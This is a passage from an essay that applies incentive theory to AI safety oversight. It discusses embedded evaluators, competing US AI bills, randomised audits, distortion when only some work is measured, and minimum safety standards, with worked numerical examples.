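Suppose the bonus is 100, G is 15 and the interest rate is 10%. The future gains are worth 150, more than the bonus, so the employer keeps its word. Now suppose a better objective measure would let the employer manage fairly well without trust, so G falls to 8. The future gains are then worth only 80, less than the bonus, and workers should no longer believe the promise. Baker and colleagues showed that a sufficiently good objective measure can make every such promise unworkable, including some that would have produced the best possible result. They also found cases where neither objective measures nor judgment works alone but a combination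 does.

Leaders at an AI company might promise that careful exploratory research will count towards promotion even when it finds nothing. In the Munich experiment, a similar promise led people to balance their effort between tasks, but the employers there could see effort more clearly than a research manager can.

Judgment also allows favouritism. A manager can promote friends and claim the promotions were based on their work, and researchers who think the manager wants good news have a reason to supply it. Using several independent judges would reduce this risk but take up more of the experts' time.

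An adequacy review applies the same method to a whole company. A regulator that fines a company must be able to defend the fine in court, which pushes it back towards what it can prove. Published criticism requires less proof but may not change anything. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a review process designed with the companies under review is not independent.

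### Evaluators inside companies

An outside evaluator who works inside the company could judge some safety work that is otherwise hard to verify. The evaluator might see an odd test result on the day it appears and hear why nobody followed it up, whereas someone who reviews the finished report learns only what its writers included.

Amodei includes "embedded evaluators" among his five principles. He had proposed in September that companies give them employee-like access, and he writes that Anthropic has since begun working with some. The SAFE AI Act would require a similar arrangement. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before release or internal use. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

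Other industries already have inspectors on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, also calls for examiners inside AI companies. It cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. These precedents suggest that the arrangement is practical. But a factory inspector can compare a part with its specification, while an examiner at an AI company often has no specification for how a model should reason.

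Evaluators also respond to how they are rewarded. If their agency counts completed tests, they will run tests and may ignore an odd result that a researcher mentions informally. Testing models before use, the duty that Hashim and colleagues describe, is among the more checkable parts of the job. Reducing distortion would also require giving evaluators time without assigned tests and a way to report doubts that are too weak to justify blocking a model.

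The evaluators may also come to see things as the company does, because they would depend on its staff for explanations and might hope to work there later. Who pays them also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, a company that chooses its evaluator could decline to rehire a strict one. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Government evaluators would not rely on company fees, but they could still be attracted by a better-paid job at the company.

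Some critics object to letting AI companies design their own oversight at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

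The SAFE AI Act better meets these objections than a voluntary programme, which a company can end. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but their main criticism is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Such a close deadline may favour auditors who can start soonest, and their reviews are likely to concentrate on documents.

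### Unpredictable criteria

Students who don't know which chapters an exam will cover have to study all of them. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). Their agent has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier, but the principal does not. If the principal announces how much each task will count, the agent can favour the easier one. If he doesn't know which task will count more, neglecting either is risky.

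Suppose an agent has ten hours, and a coin toss afterwards decides which of two tasks will earn him 1 per hour. If he spends all ten hours on one task, he gets either 10 or nothing. If he spends five on each, he gets 5 for certain. The average is the same, so an agent who dislikes risk divides his time equally, while one who cares only about the average puts every hour into the task he finds easier. The drawback of the uncertainty is that the agent bears more risk for the same total effort. Ederer and colleagues found that the uncertainty is more likely to be worthwhile when the principal badly needs effort on both tasks and the agent only slightly prefers one.

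An auditor could choose at random which commitments to examine closely or which closed investigations to reopen. Reopening every investigation would take too many experts, but reopening a few would give staff a reason to do all of them carefully. This works only if the auditor can judge an investigation once it is open, so it helps when checking takes a lot of expert time but does little when nobody knows how to check the work.

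Two other conditions may not hold for AI companies. A large company may care little about the risk of one bad audit, though the manager responsible for it probably will. Companies also can't be fined fairly unless they know what the law requires. It is therefore better to be unpredictable about what gets inspected than about the rules themselves. Similarly, in the California workplace study, the safety rules were public and workplaces were chosen for inspection at random.

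### More measurement

Measuring and rewarding the neglected work sometimes reduces the distortion. In California, chlamydia screening recovered in the first year that it earned a bonus. But if other valuable work remains unmeasured, rewarding one more task can draw further effort away from that work.

In the earlier example with three tasks, a reward of 2 for task 1 alone led to efforts of 6, 2 and 2. A second reward of 2, for task 2, changed them to 5, 5 and 1. The new reward therefore adds three units of task 2 and removes one unit each of tasks 1 and 3. It raises the total benefit only if

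3B₂ > B₁ + B₃

Suppose documents (task 1) are worth 4 per unit and exploratory risk research (task 3) is worth 10. Measuring a new task then increases the total benefit only if that task is worth more than about 4.7 per unit. Measuring a benchmark score worth 3 per unit would reduce the total benefit by 5, while measuring one worth 8 would increase it by 10. Exploratory research falls by half in both cases.

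Many AI risks do not have good measures yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan for federal regulation would rely on methods that nobody has developed. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* agrees that the tests are missing, but treats this as a reason to license private verifiers to develop them. That could work if the verifiers earn more by inventing better tests than by selling existing ones. If a law demands scores before good tests are ready, companies will work to improve whatever scores are available.

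Outsiders can also measure something, such as hours spent on open-ended research, without rewarding it. A regulator could use these figures to look for distortion, but would have to resist turning them into a target.

### Why minimum standards are worth keeping

Several of these remedies give companies and their staff more discretion, which can make inaction harder to detect. If an exploratory team on a fixed wage reports nothing for a year, it may have searched well, searched badly or hardly searched at all. By contrast, a reviewer with a checklist can find out whether a company has an engineer on call.

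A minimum standard also has no effect on a company that already meets it, unlike a reward for every extra unit of checkable work. Suppose every company in the first example of this section had to do at least four units of documents, with a penalty large enough to ensure compliance. A company with m = 6 does four units anyway, so the benefit stays at 56. For a company with m = 0, the benefit rises from 0 to 16. Companies in between may do slightly worse, by at most 2.7 (at m = 2), because the rule makes them replace some investigation with documents. A low minimum therefore prevents the worst neglect while doing little harm to careful companies. If the minimum rises to eight units, the company with m = 6 cuts its investigation from four units to two, and the benefit falls to 52.

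The argument for government safety standards is strongest when careless companies cause most of the danger. ARI and the other groups contend that AI companies have broken public trust and cannot set their own safety rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes common hazard levels with required safeguards for each, as the US government already has for nuclear facilities. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

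Some companies will do only what the standard requires, so the best items to require are safeguards that a careful company would want anyway and whose absence is plainly dangerous, as with the rules behind California's workplace inspections. One might be a monthly test that each safeguard a company relies on is switched on and covers all the traffic it should. This test requires little judgment, and it might have caught Anthropic's eleven-month gap in classifier protections within weeks.
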